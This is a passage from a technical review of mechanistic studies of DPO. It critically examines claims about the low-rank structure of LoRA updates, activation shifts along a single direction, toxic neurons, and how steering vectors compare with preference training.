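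The linearised model suggests a reason. In the earlier example, 1,000 pairs had the features $c + 3e_i$, and with consistent labels the first step lay almost entirely along the shared direction $c$. If the labels were random instead, the contributions along $c$ would mostly cancel, but $c$ would still hold 10% of the squared length of the first step on average, compared with 0.09% for each individual direction $e_i$. Random labels can therefore leave a dominant direction, the one along which the pairs differ most. The labels determine the sign of the weight change along that direction, but the overlap score ignores the sign.

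The control is limited because it shares the unswapped half of its labels with the DPO run and covers only one small model. Preference learning was also weak, with an average DPO loss of 0.69, close to its starting value of $\log 2$. The margins did move, since the control's average loss was 0.83, as expected if typical margins were about 1 in either direction and unrelated to the labels. A longer run that fitted its pairs closely could still develop strong directions that depend on the preferences.

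### Effective rank in LoRA updates

Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed case that the strong directions have a distinct function. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 64 and tracked the singular values of each matrix's update. In their first setup, Qwen2.5-0.5B with synthetic preferences, the median effective rank was 43.57 at step 31, 41.48 at step 93, 42.60 at step 217 and 42.03 at step 837, while the largest singular value grew from about 0.0014 to 0.0170. They conclude that the strong directions form early and that a substantial tail of weaker ones remains.

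They then compared early and final checkpoints in 12 settings, which covered three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B), two training methods (DPO and GRPO), and both synthetic and benchmark-derived preferences. In each setting, the largest singular values stood out more at the final checkpoint and the tail of smaller ones persisted, though the steepness varied. This comparison relies on plots of the singular values, without effective ranks or a noise baseline.

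LoRA caps the rank of all these updates at 64 before training begins, which is 7% of the maximum for a matrix with 896 rows and columns. An effective rank of 42 is not low relative to that cap, although it is lower than the value of about 63 expected for the product of two random matrices of these sizes. Most of that gap already existed at step 31, and the later changes amount to about two directions out of 64.

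The effective rank is also a poor measure of how much the largest singular values dominate. At the last checkpoint, the top three were about 0.0170, 0.0069 and 0.0059. If the other 61 were all 0.001, the effective rank would be 41, close to the reported median, even though the largest value would account for 67% of the sum of squares and the top three for 86%. Reporting the stable rank as well would show this dominance.

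### Using the head or the tail alone

Zhang and colleagues trained two DPO adapters from the same base model. The training tasks for Run-Direct mostly needed a short, direct calculation, while those for Run-Deliberate more often needed several explicit steps. They then split each matrix's update into a head, containing the 16 strongest directions, and a tail, containing the rest. To find out what each part does, they loaded it into the base model on its own.

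They tested the models on tasks like those in training, tasks that required more transfer, and "trap" tasks designed to expose shortcuts and unnecessary deliberation. An answer counted as correct only if the text after a fixed marker matched the true answer exactly. In the results below, the first three columns show the mean of the accuracies on standard and reworded questions. The last three come from a separate experiment that restricted the update during training.

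| Adapter | Loaded after training: familiar | Transfer | Trap | Restricted during training: familiar | Transfer | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 6.2% | 29.2% | 13.9% | 6.8% | 29.4% |
| Direct, full | 22.8% | 5.3% | 50.0% | 27.8% | 11.5% | 50.6% |
| Direct, head only | 0.9% | 2.7% | 13.2% | 16.3% | 1.0% | 30.5% |
| Direct, tail only | 14.5% | 6.2% | 28.9% | 13.9% | 6.8% | 29.4% |
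| Deliberate, full | 23.0% | 2.1% | 49.9% | 32.5% | 6.6% | 56.5% |
| Deliberate, head only | 4.3% | 16.0% | 45.0% | 19.8% | 2.3% | 31.8% |
| Deliberate, tail only | 14.5% | 6.2% | 28.2% | 13.9% | 6.8% | 29.4% |

With the tail alone, the model behaves almost exactly like the base model. The head changes its behaviour a great deal, which is why Zhang and colleagues say the head dominates. But the head alone does not reproduce DPO's gains. Run-Direct's full adapter raised accuracy on familiar tasks from 14.5% to 22.8%, while its head alone lowered it to 0.9%.

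The paper measures similarity by the average absolute difference between two models' accuracies. By this measure, the model with the full adapter is closer in both runs to the base model, which has no adapter, than to the model with only the adapter's head. The differences are 10.2 and 20.5 percentage points for Run-Direct, and 11.1 and 12.5 for Run-Deliberate.

A tail that has no effect alone can therefore have a large effect when combined with the head. Strict scoring may partly explain this. If the head alone often disrupted the answer format, a small correction from the tail could turn many failures into correct answers. Comparing the log-probabilities of the correct answers would show whether the two parts interact or whether the scoring exaggerates a small change.

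The tail may also have little effect on its own because it is small. Testing this would require comparing it with a head scaled down to the same size, which this experiment did not do. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* made a related comparison on the whole post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B, which came from more than DPO. Halving every direction below a cutoff based on the stable rank changed GSM8K accuracy only from 62.3% to 62.9%. Shrinking all directions equally, to give an update of the same size, raised it to 65.8%. In that test, the size of the update mattered more than which directions were shrunk.

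### Exchanging heads between runs

Zhang and colleagues next combined the head from one run with the tail from the other. Each mixed adapter behaved most like the run its head came from, which they take as evidence that the head carries a run's style of problem-solving.

Adding Run-Direct's own tail to its head changed the accuracies by 20.5 points on average, but adding Run-Deliberate's tail changed them by only 3.4. Run-Deliberate's head changed by 12.5 points with its own tail and 3.2 with Run-Direct's. The mixed adapters remained far from the full adapters that had supplied their heads, by 18.3 points for Run-Direct's head and 10.8 for Run-Deliberate's. A tail from another run could not replace the original one, so the tail seems to contain corrections that fit a particular head. This is plausible, because training adjusted the two together.

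### Training with only one part

Zhang and colleagues also restricted the update after every optimiser step, keeping either the 16 strongest directions of each matrix's update (the head) or everything except those 16. Training with only the head reached 16.3% and 19.8% accuracy on familiar tasks, compared with 27.8% and 32.5% for unrestricted training. On the transfer tasks, accuracy fell below that of the base model. They conclude that the head matters for learning but is not enough on its own.

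A simple example shows how a head can dominate the final behaviour and still be insufficient for learning. Suppose that one direction adds $m$ to the margin of 90% of the pairs and subtracts $m$ from the rest. If training can use only this direction, it stops at $m = \log 9 \approx 2.2$, where the gradients from the two groups cancel, and the model ranks the exceptions wrongly. If each exception also has a weak direction of its own, training can use that direction to fit it. The exceptions then oppose the shared direction less, so it continues to grow. Removing the shared direction from the finished update affects nearly all the pairs, while removing the weak directions affects only the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which the head contains what many pairs have in common and the tail contains more conditional behaviour, but they have not tested it directly.

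Their result for the tail may be an artefact of the procedure. Training with only the tail gave the same accuracies as the base model to four decimal places, on all three kinds of task and in both runs. As they describe it, each projection rewrites the update as two LoRA factors and fills the unused columns of $B$ and rows of $A$ with zeros. A column's gradient is zero when the matching row is zero, and vice versa, so when both are zero neither gets a gradient. Under plain gradient descent, removing the 16 strongest directions at every step would therefore reduce the rank from 64 to zero in four steps, and the adapter would stay at zero. Momentum could make it slightly nonzero again, but the next projections would again remove the strongest directions.

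The same problem affects the head-only runs. After the first projection, the adapter is effectively a rank-16 LoRA adapter whose factors are both very small, whereas an ordinary run starts with $A$ at a normal size. Its poor results could come from this unusual start rather than from the missing directions. Training an ordinary rank-16 adapter on the same pairs would separate the two explanations.

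### Shuffled pairs

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a stable head requires coherent preferences. In a quarter, half or all of the training examples, they kept the prompt but replaced its two responses with those from another randomly chosen example.

| Share of pairs replaced | Direct: familiar | Direct: trap | Deliberate: familiar | Deliberate: trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.8% | 50.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
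| 25% | 16.1% | 42.4% | 24.3% | 38.6% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 23.0% | 21.0% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 9.5% | 24.8% | 3.1% | 22.4% |

With all the pairs replaced, both models did worse than the base model, which scored 13.9% on familiar tasks and 29.4% on trap tasks. This is unsurprising because the preferred response now usually answers a different question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment measures only behaviour and does not show how shuffling affects the head or the tail.

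The singular values hardly changed in the swapped-label control. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* also trained the base model to predict Wikipedia text with its words in random order. That update was the most concentrated of those from the paper's own Qwen runs, with 9% of its squared size in the first direction. Swapping labels and reordering words differ from shuffling pairs, but both results suggest that strong directions can form without coherent supervision. Measuring the singular values of the shuffled-pair adapters would test this in Zhang and colleagues' setting.

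### The same update from different seeds

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained one DPO model on helpfulness labels and another on the same pairs with every label reversed. They subtracted the second model's weights from the first's to get a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and did the same for harmlessness. Adding these vectors to a base model in different proportions changes how helpful and harmless the model is without further training. This can look like evidence of low rank, but the result is about whole updates.

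They repeated the process with three random seeds. For three base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the average cosine similarity between vectors from different seeds was 0.979 to 0.999. They also made the three vectors the columns of a matrix. Its first eigenvalue (here a squared singular value) was far larger than the other two, so they concluded that the vectors lie along a single dominant direction.

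This restates the cosine similarities. For three vectors of length 1 whose pairwise cosine is $\rho$, the eigenvalues are

$$1+2\rho,\quad 1-\rho,\quad 1-\rho.$$

At $\rho = 0.999$ they are 2.998, 0.001 and 0.001, so the first is about 3,000 times as large as each of the others. Each column contains the change to every weight in the model. If three runs made the same full-rank change to a weight matrix, this test would again find one dominant direction. The test shows that DPO is reproducible, but it doesn't measure the rank of the change to any matrix.

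We can learn more about what the labels contribute from the models trained on reversed labels. If DPO depended only on the labels, we might expect reversing them to reverse the update, giving a cosine of −1 between the original and reversed updates. Liang and colleagues found values between −0.47 and −0.71. If the two updates have equal length and cosine $\rho$, the part they share accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the squared length, which is 14–27% here, and the rest reverses with the labels.

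This result is compatible with the swapped-label control, although the two may seem to conflict. Reversing the labels mostly moves the weights the opposite way along the same line, and a comparison of directions that ignores sign would count that as agreement. The two experiments are consistent with the model and the responses largely determining the available directions, while the labels determine which way the weights move along them. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments differ in their models, datasets and measures.

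Liang and colleagues also tested PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and its updates were less consistent across seeds than DPO's. For an 8-billion-weight model, PPO's helpfulness updates had an average cosine of 0.925 across seeds and its reversed updates 0.874, but the differences between the two had a cosine of only 0.257. For DPO, all three values were at least 0.998. A likely explanation is that much of PPO's update was the same whether or not the reward was reversed, so subtracting one update from the other removed the reproducible part and left mostly noise.

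### Updates for different preferences

Different preferences can also produce partly similar updates. The cosine between Liang and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness vectors was 0.34 to 0.40. By contrast, Erdogan compared helpfulness and verbosity updates layer by layer and found cosines close to zero in most layers. The cosines were even closer to zero when training used the linear approximation instead of the full network. He interprets this as a clean separation between the two preferences.

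Unrelated updates of this size should have cosines near zero, since two random changes to 10 million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. Liang and colleagues' larger values therefore need an explanation, such as a trait that both kinds of label favour. Erdogan's near-zero values may only mean that the two datasets have little in common.

Erdogan also found larger updates in the feed-forward blocks than in the attention blocks, but in Llama-3.2-1B, the model he used, the feed-forward blocks have nearly five times as many weights. If every weight moved by the same amount, as it roughly does in Adam's early steps, their updates would be about 2.2 times as long. Dividing each length by the square root of the number of weights would show whether DPO favours those blocks. Linearised training put more of its update in the deeper layers, while ordinary DPO spread it more evenly.

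He then recorded how each update changed the activation at the last token and applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in two sets of data that vary together. The correlations between the helpfulness and verbosity changes fell off faster with linearised training, which suggests that the two changes shared fewer directions.

None of these comparisons measures rank. Two weight updates can have a cosine of zero even if both have full rank. The 2×2 identity matrix and the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 are an example.

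## Whether DPO moves activations along one direction

According to Raina and colleagues, DPO adds nearly the same vector to a model's final activations whatever the prompt, and so changes how the model behaves but not what it believes. The weight updates in the previous section had hundreds of directions per matrix, but that doesn't rule this out, because a full-rank update can still move activations along a single line. Their argument has five steps:

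1. For two candidate next tokens, the difference in log-probability is linear in the final activation.
2. The DPO loss therefore pulls the activation along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors.
3. These differences point in similar directions across preference pairs.
4. Training therefore adds nearly one fixed vector to the activations.
5. So DPO changes behaviour and not belief.

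The statements about log-probabilities and the gradient are exact for a single token. Only experiments can show whether the differences share a direction, and the conclusion about belief wouldn't follow even if they did.

### From a gradient to a shift

Let $h(x)$ be the final activation and $e_y$ the output vector of token $y$. Two candidate tokens after the same prompt have the same normalising factor, which cancels in the difference between their log-probabilities. That difference is therefore $h(x)\cdot v$, where $v = e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$, and the gradient of the pair's DPO loss with respect to $h(x)$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v$. The direction of this gradient depends on the token pair, because $v$ for "Yes" over "No" is a different vector from $v$ for "Paris" over "London".

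To illustrate the shared direction, Raina and colleagues computed the gradient at a grid of points around an activation and found that all the gradients pointed the same way. For a given preference pair, this follows from the formula, because the gradient at every point is $-v$ times a positive number. A test of whether the direction is shared would compare $v$ across pairs.

In Im and Li's persona data, every comparison is between Yes and No, so the gradients for all the pairs lie along one line. Half of them point towards Yes and half towards No, which makes their average close to zero. A fixed vector along that line would push every answer the same way, so it could not reproduce shifts that lie on the line but point in opposite directions.

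DPO also doesn't adjust activations directly. It adjusts weights that all prompts use. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the weights, one small gradient step on $n$ single-token pairs changes the activation for any prompt $x$ by about

$$\Delta h(x) \approx \frac{\eta\beta}{n}\sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\, J(x)J(x_i)^\top v_i,$$

with the output vectors held fixed. Each product $J(x)J(x_i)^\top$ is a square matrix that can rotate and stretch $v_i$. The same $v_i$ can thus shift two prompts in different directions. Conversely, very different $v_i$ can produce similar shifts if these matrices favour one output direction, in which case the shared shift comes from the network and not from the preferences.

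Longer responses add another complication. *MetaSteer* points out that the identity is exact only at the position $k$ where the two responses first differ. The full gap in log-probability is

$$h_k\cdot v_k + \sum_{t>k}\log\pi(y^+_t\mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \sum_{t>k}\log\pi(y^-_t\mid x, y^-_{<t}).$$

After position $k$ the two contexts differ, so the activations also differ and the normalising factors no longer cancel. If two 200-token responses differ from the first token, the identity applies to one of the 200 positions.

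### What a fixed shift could do

Suppose that training did add the same vector $\alpha d$ to every final activation. The new probabilities would be

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\alpha b_y}, \qquad b_y = d\cdot e_y.$$

Because $b_y$ doesn't depend on the prompt, a fixed shift in the final activation is equivalent to giving each token a bonus or penalty that stays the same in every context.

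A word list can still produce behaviour that looks selective, because the original model already distinguishes between prompts. Suppose the original model opens with a refusal 1% of the time for harmless requests and 50% of the time for harmful ones. Adding 3 to the log-odds of refusing raises these figures to 17% and 95%. The list can't make refusals rarer for harmless requests while making them more common for harmful ones, because that requires a shift whose sign depends on the prompt.

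Raina and colleagues allow for this in one place, where they write the shift as $\alpha(x)$ times a fixed direction. This claim is much weaker, because $\alpha(x)$ can be as complicated as the network that computes it. The single direction would then describe where the change appears, but not what determines when the model applies it.

The word-list argument applies only to the final activation. A fixed vector added at an earlier layer passes through further non-linear layers, so its effect on the output can vary with the context.

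### Measuring the shift

Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final activation from the trained model's, then averaged these shifts to get one vector, $v^\star$. The paper's best evidence is that most shifts had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 with $v^\star$, which means that 85–92% of a typical shift's squared length lies along the average direction. Two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

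They also put the shifts in a matrix and computed its singular values. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, both for LLaMA-2-7B and for a model they list as Mistral-1.3B. They describe the change as effectively rank-one.

Together, the two results suggest a longer tail than that description implies. At a cosine of 0.94, about 12% of the squared length lies outside the shared direction. No other direction can hold more than 1% as much squared length as the first, so if the shifts have similar lengths, the remainder must be spread over at least a dozen directions. A spectrum with one singular value of 1 and thirteen of 0.1 has an effective rank of about 8. Whether the change counts as rank-one therefore depends on the measure, as it does for the spectral heads in the weights.

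The remainder may also matter more than its size suggests, because it contains the part of DPO's change that varies from prompt to prompt. Comparing the trained model's output probabilities with those of the original model with $v^\star$ added to its activations would show how much of DPO's effect the average shift reproduces.

Two features of the experiment could make the shifts look more uniform than they usually are. The activations come from the end of the prompt, where a general change in how responses open would appear for every prompt. Raina and colleagues also used $\beta = 1$, ten times the default in the original DPO experiments, so training tends to move the model less.

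There is no control run either. In a small model, swapping half the labels left the leading directions in the weights much the same, so a shared activation shift might also appear when there is no consistent preference to learn. If the shift does depend on the labels, it could come from a trait that most preferred responses share rather than from a bias in the optimiser.

Another gap between the theory and the measurements is that the theory is about differences between output vectors, while the cosines are about the average activation shift. Raina and colleagues use the same symbol for both and equate them in their conclusion, but don't report how closely the two align.

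In one steering experiment, they moved the original model's activations along $v$, the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' output vectors. Automatic ratings improved and toxicity fell up to a point, after which the responses drifted away from the request. Some improvement was to be expected, because adding $\lambda v$ to the activation raises the preferred token's log-odds by $\lambda\|v\|^2$. In a second experiment, they moved the trained model's activations back along the average shift, and its behaviour returned close to that of the original model. This result is more informative because one vector worked for all prompts.

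### Behaviour and belief

Even if DPO works by adding a single vector, that is weak evidence for Raina and colleagues' conclusion that the resulting alignment is superficial. We can infer little from the number of directions in a change about whether it affects beliefs. If a model represented the truth of a statement along one direction, a rank-one shift along that direction would change which statements the model treats as true. Memorising a thousand unrelated phrasings could take hundreds of directions without changing any belief.

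Reversibility doesn't settle whether the change is shallow either, because subtracting any change to the activations or weights undoes it, whatever it encodes. One vector approximately undoes DPO for many prompts, which is evidence that the change is uniform across prompts, but a uniform change need not be shallow.

Finding out whether training changed a model's beliefs would require testing how far a trained preference extends. For example, one could train a model to give a different answer to a question, then check whether its answers to related questions change to match and whether it uses the new answer when reasoning about something else. Raina and colleagues cite work in which aligned models fail on adversarial or reworded prompts. These failures suggest that the training generalised poorly, but a change along many directions could generalise just as poorly.

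### Middle layers or upper layers

Raina and colleagues found the strongest concentration of singular values in layers 22 to 30 of 32. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, places the important change halfway up. He compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its Instruct version on 80 preference pairs. His method, activation patching, replaces one layer's activations in one model with those from another to see how much of a behaviour transfers with them. He measured how much this changed the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one.

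Patching the Instruct model's activations into the base model raised this difference most in the middle layers. Chaudhury then used LASSO, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect from how far each layer's activations had moved. Only layer 8 (counting from 0) had a non-zero coefficient. He also replaced the patched activations at layer 9 with an approximation that kept only four directions. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. He concludes that alignment is localised, directional and low-rank.

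The paper calls the Instruct model a DPO model in one place and a product of supervised fine-tuning in another, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference pairs.

The regression is also weaker evidence for a single layer than it seems. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. LASSO tends to keep only one of several nearly interchangeable predictors. The coefficient for layer 8 was also negative (−0.18), so pairs whose layer-8 activations moved further showed a smaller gain.

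Chaudhury decomposed the Instruct model's activations rather than the difference between the two models, so the low-rank result doesn't show how DPO changed the activations. The result needs to be compared with the same approximation of the base model's activations, because a few directions can dominate a layer's activations before any preference training. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the variance the four directions keep: about 15% in the text and a ratio of 0.986 in the table.

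An average effect of 160 is suspiciously large, since it multiplies the odds by $e^{160}$. Response length might explain it, because the log-probabilities are summed over tokens. A patch that lowered every token's log-probability by 4 would raise the difference by 160 whenever the dispreferred response was 40 tokens longer. In Chaudhury's controls, patching in random noise had almost no effect, which is evidence against this explanation, but he didn't run a control with a low-rank approximation.

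The small effect in the late layers is also hard to explain. If a patch replaces the last layer's output at every position, the base model should produce nearly the same probabilities as the Instruct model. A small effect there would imply that the two models hardly differ on these pairs, and then the middle-layer patches would be causing a change that fine-tuning itself did not. Patching from the base model into the Instruct model also changed little. Chaudhury interprets this as a one-way flow of alignment information, but if the middle-layer change were decisive, removing it should have weakened the preference.

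The two papers' findings about layers may be compatible. A change that enters the residual stream at a middle layer is still present near the final layer, along with everything later layers have added in response. Singular values show where the accumulated shift is most uniform, while patching shows where replacing activations affects the output. Comparing the results would require both measurements on the same model, before and after DPO.

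### Toxic neurons

The evidence is more detailed for toxicity, where researchers have broken DPO's effect down by neuron. In a feed-forward layer, each neuron $i$ has an activation $m_i$ that depends on the input and a fixed output vector $v_i$. The layer adds $\sum_i m_i v_i$ to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed that DPO reduces toxicity by keeping the activations of a few toxic neurons low. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) tested this by switching off the most toxic neurons, and attributed only 31.8% of the reduction to them. DPO also made "anti-toxic" neurons more active, while some of its other changes increased toxicity.

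Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) give a fuller analysis of four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They trained each model on 24,576 pairs that contrasted toxic with non-toxic text, then scored its continuations of 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic language. To define a toxic direction, they trained a linear classifier on final-layer activations. They then set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and measured how much toxicity fell. The last three columns give this fall as a percentage of the fall under DPO.

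| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons | Four groups of neurons | One fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 94% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% | 50% |

The contribution along the toxic direction fell during DPO for about half of all neurons. Yang and colleagues divide these neurons into four groups, by whether their output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. Activations fell in the two groups that point towards toxicity and rose in the two that point away from it.

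This pattern follows from how the neurons were chosen. Output vectors hardly changed during training (their cosine with the originals was 0.99), so a neuron's contribution to toxicity could fall only if its activation moved in the corresponding direction. The informative results are the number of neurons involved and the share of DPO's effect they reproduce together. The figures above 100% probably arise because the patch leaves out the neurons that moved towards toxicity.

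These findings refute the idea that DPO reduces toxicity through a few neurons, but not the idea that it does so by moving activations along one direction. The patch gave every prompt the same target activations, averaged over all prompts and tokens, and still reproduced most of DPO's effect on toxicity. This is close to what Raina and colleagues would predict. A useful control would set the same neurons to their average activations from before DPO, since fixing half of a model's neurons at constant values might reduce toxicity by itself.

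### How many small changes add up

A change spread over thousands of neurons can still lie mostly along one direction. Suppose that a layer has 10,000 neurons whose output vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. A typical neuron's output vector is nearly orthogonal to the toxic direction, with a cosine of about 0.012 in absolute value. Now suppose that every activation changes by the same small amount $\delta$, decreasing if the neuron points towards toxicity and increasing if it points away.

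These contributions have the same sign along the toxic direction, so they add up to $10{,}000 \times 0.0125\,\delta \approx 125\delta$. In the other 4,095 dimensions they are random and mostly cancel, leaving a total length of about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\,\delta = 100\delta$. So 61% of the shift's squared length lies along the toxic direction, and the component in that direction is about 80 times as large as a typical component in any other. The 256 neurons that point most strongly towards toxicity supply about 7% of the shift along the toxic direction, which is within the range that Yang and colleagues measured.

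The example assumes that every neuron moves away from toxicity. In the real models, only 52–58% did. If 55% of the neurons in the example moved away from toxicity and 45% towards it, all by the same amount, the sum along the toxic direction would fall to $12.5\delta$ and its share of the squared length to 1.5%. It would still be the largest single component by a wide margin, but most of the change would lie in other directions. The toxic direction's share could be higher if the neurons that moved away from toxicity moved further than the others. Neuron counts are therefore not enough to establish whether DPO's shift is one-dimensional. Establishing this requires the singular values of the summed shifts across prompts, which Yang and colleagues don't report.

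They built an intervention on the same principle. It changes the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, with the sign set by whether the neuron points towards the toxic direction. It reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama-3.1-8B and more than DPO did in the other three models. It did somewhat worse than DPO on a measure of text quality, scoring 0.196 compared with 0.221 for Llama-3.1-8B. One direction can thus determine the signs of thousands of small changes. But each change is proportional to the neuron's current activation, so the intervention adds a different vector for each prompt.

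### Imitating DPO with a vector

The last column of the table comes closest to comparing DPO directly with a steering vector. Yang and colleagues subtracted the toxic direction from the final-layer activation at every token, at a strength that kept the text fluent, and achieved 50–94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Toxicity is a favourable case for this method, because a fixed shift at the final layer makes a fixed set of tokens less likely, and the tokens most aligned with this direction were mainly swear words. The remaining gap doesn't prove that DPO does more than move activations along one direction, since a direction that classifies text well may not be the best one for changing it.

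Other methods compute better vectors. BiPO, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, freezes the model and trains only a vector $u$ that it adds at one layer, with a loss much like DPO's. If $o_i(u)$ is the log-odds of the preferred response with the vector in place, the margin is

$$m_i(u) = \beta\,\big(o_i(u) - o_i(0)\big).$$

BiPO also trains $-u$ on the reversed pairs, so the same vector can strengthen or weaken a trait. RePS is a similar objective without a reference model. Residual steering can also work without training, using the difference between activations for preferred and dispreferred responses as its vector.

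When such a vector works well, it proves that a simple solution exists, but full DPO may not find that solution, because it can change billions of weights while BiPO can change only the vector. In the earlier example of a pair with the margin $2a+b$, changing the first weight alone was enough, but gradient descent changed both. To see how similar the two solutions are, one could train a BiPO vector and a full DPO model on the same pairs and compare their activation shifts at equal margins.

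The mathematics gives a reason to expect differences. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, set out, the three common interventions change a layer's output in different ways:

| Intervention | Change in the layer's output for input $h$ |
|---|---|
| Weight update | $\Delta W\,h + \Delta b$ |
| LoRA | $BA\,h$ |
| Steering vector | $\Delta b$ |

Only the steering vector's contribution is the same for every input, but Xu and colleagues found that all three behave alike as their strength increases. They trained each kind at one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT and of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using both ordinary fine-tuning and RePS, and then multiplied the result by different factors. The log-odds of the response with the target trait first changed linearly, then curved and levelled off. The model's ability to produce a sensible answer, with or without the trait, was highest near zero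 strength and declined in both directions.

These similar curves are weak evidence for a common mechanism. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, so we would expect a straight line near zero from any intervention, even a complicated one. The similar flattening is more interesting. Xu and colleagues attribute it to activations leaving the region in which the later layers work reliably, but any large change to the activations could have that effect.

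### Which behaviours fit one vector

How well a single direction works seems to depend on the behaviour. *MetaSteer* uses DPO to train LoRA adapters on a model's attention matrices, with pairs covering many concepts at once, and names the desired concept in the input. For 150 concepts and six models, it compares the adapter's average activation shift with an ordinary steering vector for the same concept. The two agreed more for changes that affect a whole response, such as its language or format, than for those that depend on context, such as how an argument develops.

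A low cosine in this test doesn't rule out a fixed direction, as the paper acknowledges, because the adapter could be using a different direction from the steering vector. Averaging over prompts also doesn't show how much the shift varies between them. The adapter beat prompting on all six models on AxBench, a steering benchmark (1.55 against 1.32 out of 2 for Llama-3.1-8B). Showing that context-dependent shifts are responsible for this result would require comparing the adapter with a fixed vector trained on the same pairs.

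Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) found a similar divide with ordinary steering vectors in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each vector was the average activation over responses with a trait minus the average over responses without it. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal or informal tone were among the easiest traits to produce in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the hardest. It makes sense that a fixed vector would fail on rhyme, because the right word depends on how an earlier line ended.

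Many vectors also worked less well on new tasks. Subbiah and colleagues used short general questions to choose each vector's strength and layer, then applied it to summaries and emails. The vectors for second-person narration and headed sections had much weaker effects on these tasks, while the vector for tweet style had a stronger one. If DPO acted only as a steering vector of this kind, its effects would probably vary between tasks in the same way, but Subbiah and colleagues didn't test a DPO model.

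Combining vectors reduced their effect further. With two traits at once, the average score for each trait fell by 20 to 40 points out of 100 for Qwen and 16 to 26 for Llama, depending on the method. With four traits, most methods had little or no measurable effect. This is partly because one method averages $n$ vectors of length 1 and multiplies the result by a fixed strength. If the vectors are at right angles, each is applied at only $1/n$ of the strength it would have alone, and the total shift shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The smaller shift also explains why the text became more coherent with more traits.

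These limits apply to imitation by averaged vectors, and a vector trained on preference pairs might do better. When Im and Li increased the number of personas, they found that DPO itself has trouble with several preferences at once. A closer comparison would be to train models with DPO on one, two and four of these writing preferences and count the directions in their activation shifts. If each preference adds a direction, DPO is not limited to a single vector, even if one dominates when the training data reward a single trait.

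Even one direction may combine several traits. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. It might split DPO's average shift into features for politeness, length and caution. The shifts on different prompts would still lie along a single direction if training always moved these features in the same proportions, but they would span several if the proportions varied with the prompt.

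Researchers could test this by decomposing the activation shift for each prompt into features, then changing one feature at a time to see which ones affect the response. According to *MetaSteer*'s review of such methods, feature dictionaries are available only for some model families, and a feature's meaning and causal role can differ between models and tasks. A decomposition would therefore give candidates for what DPO changed, and researchers would still need to test each one.
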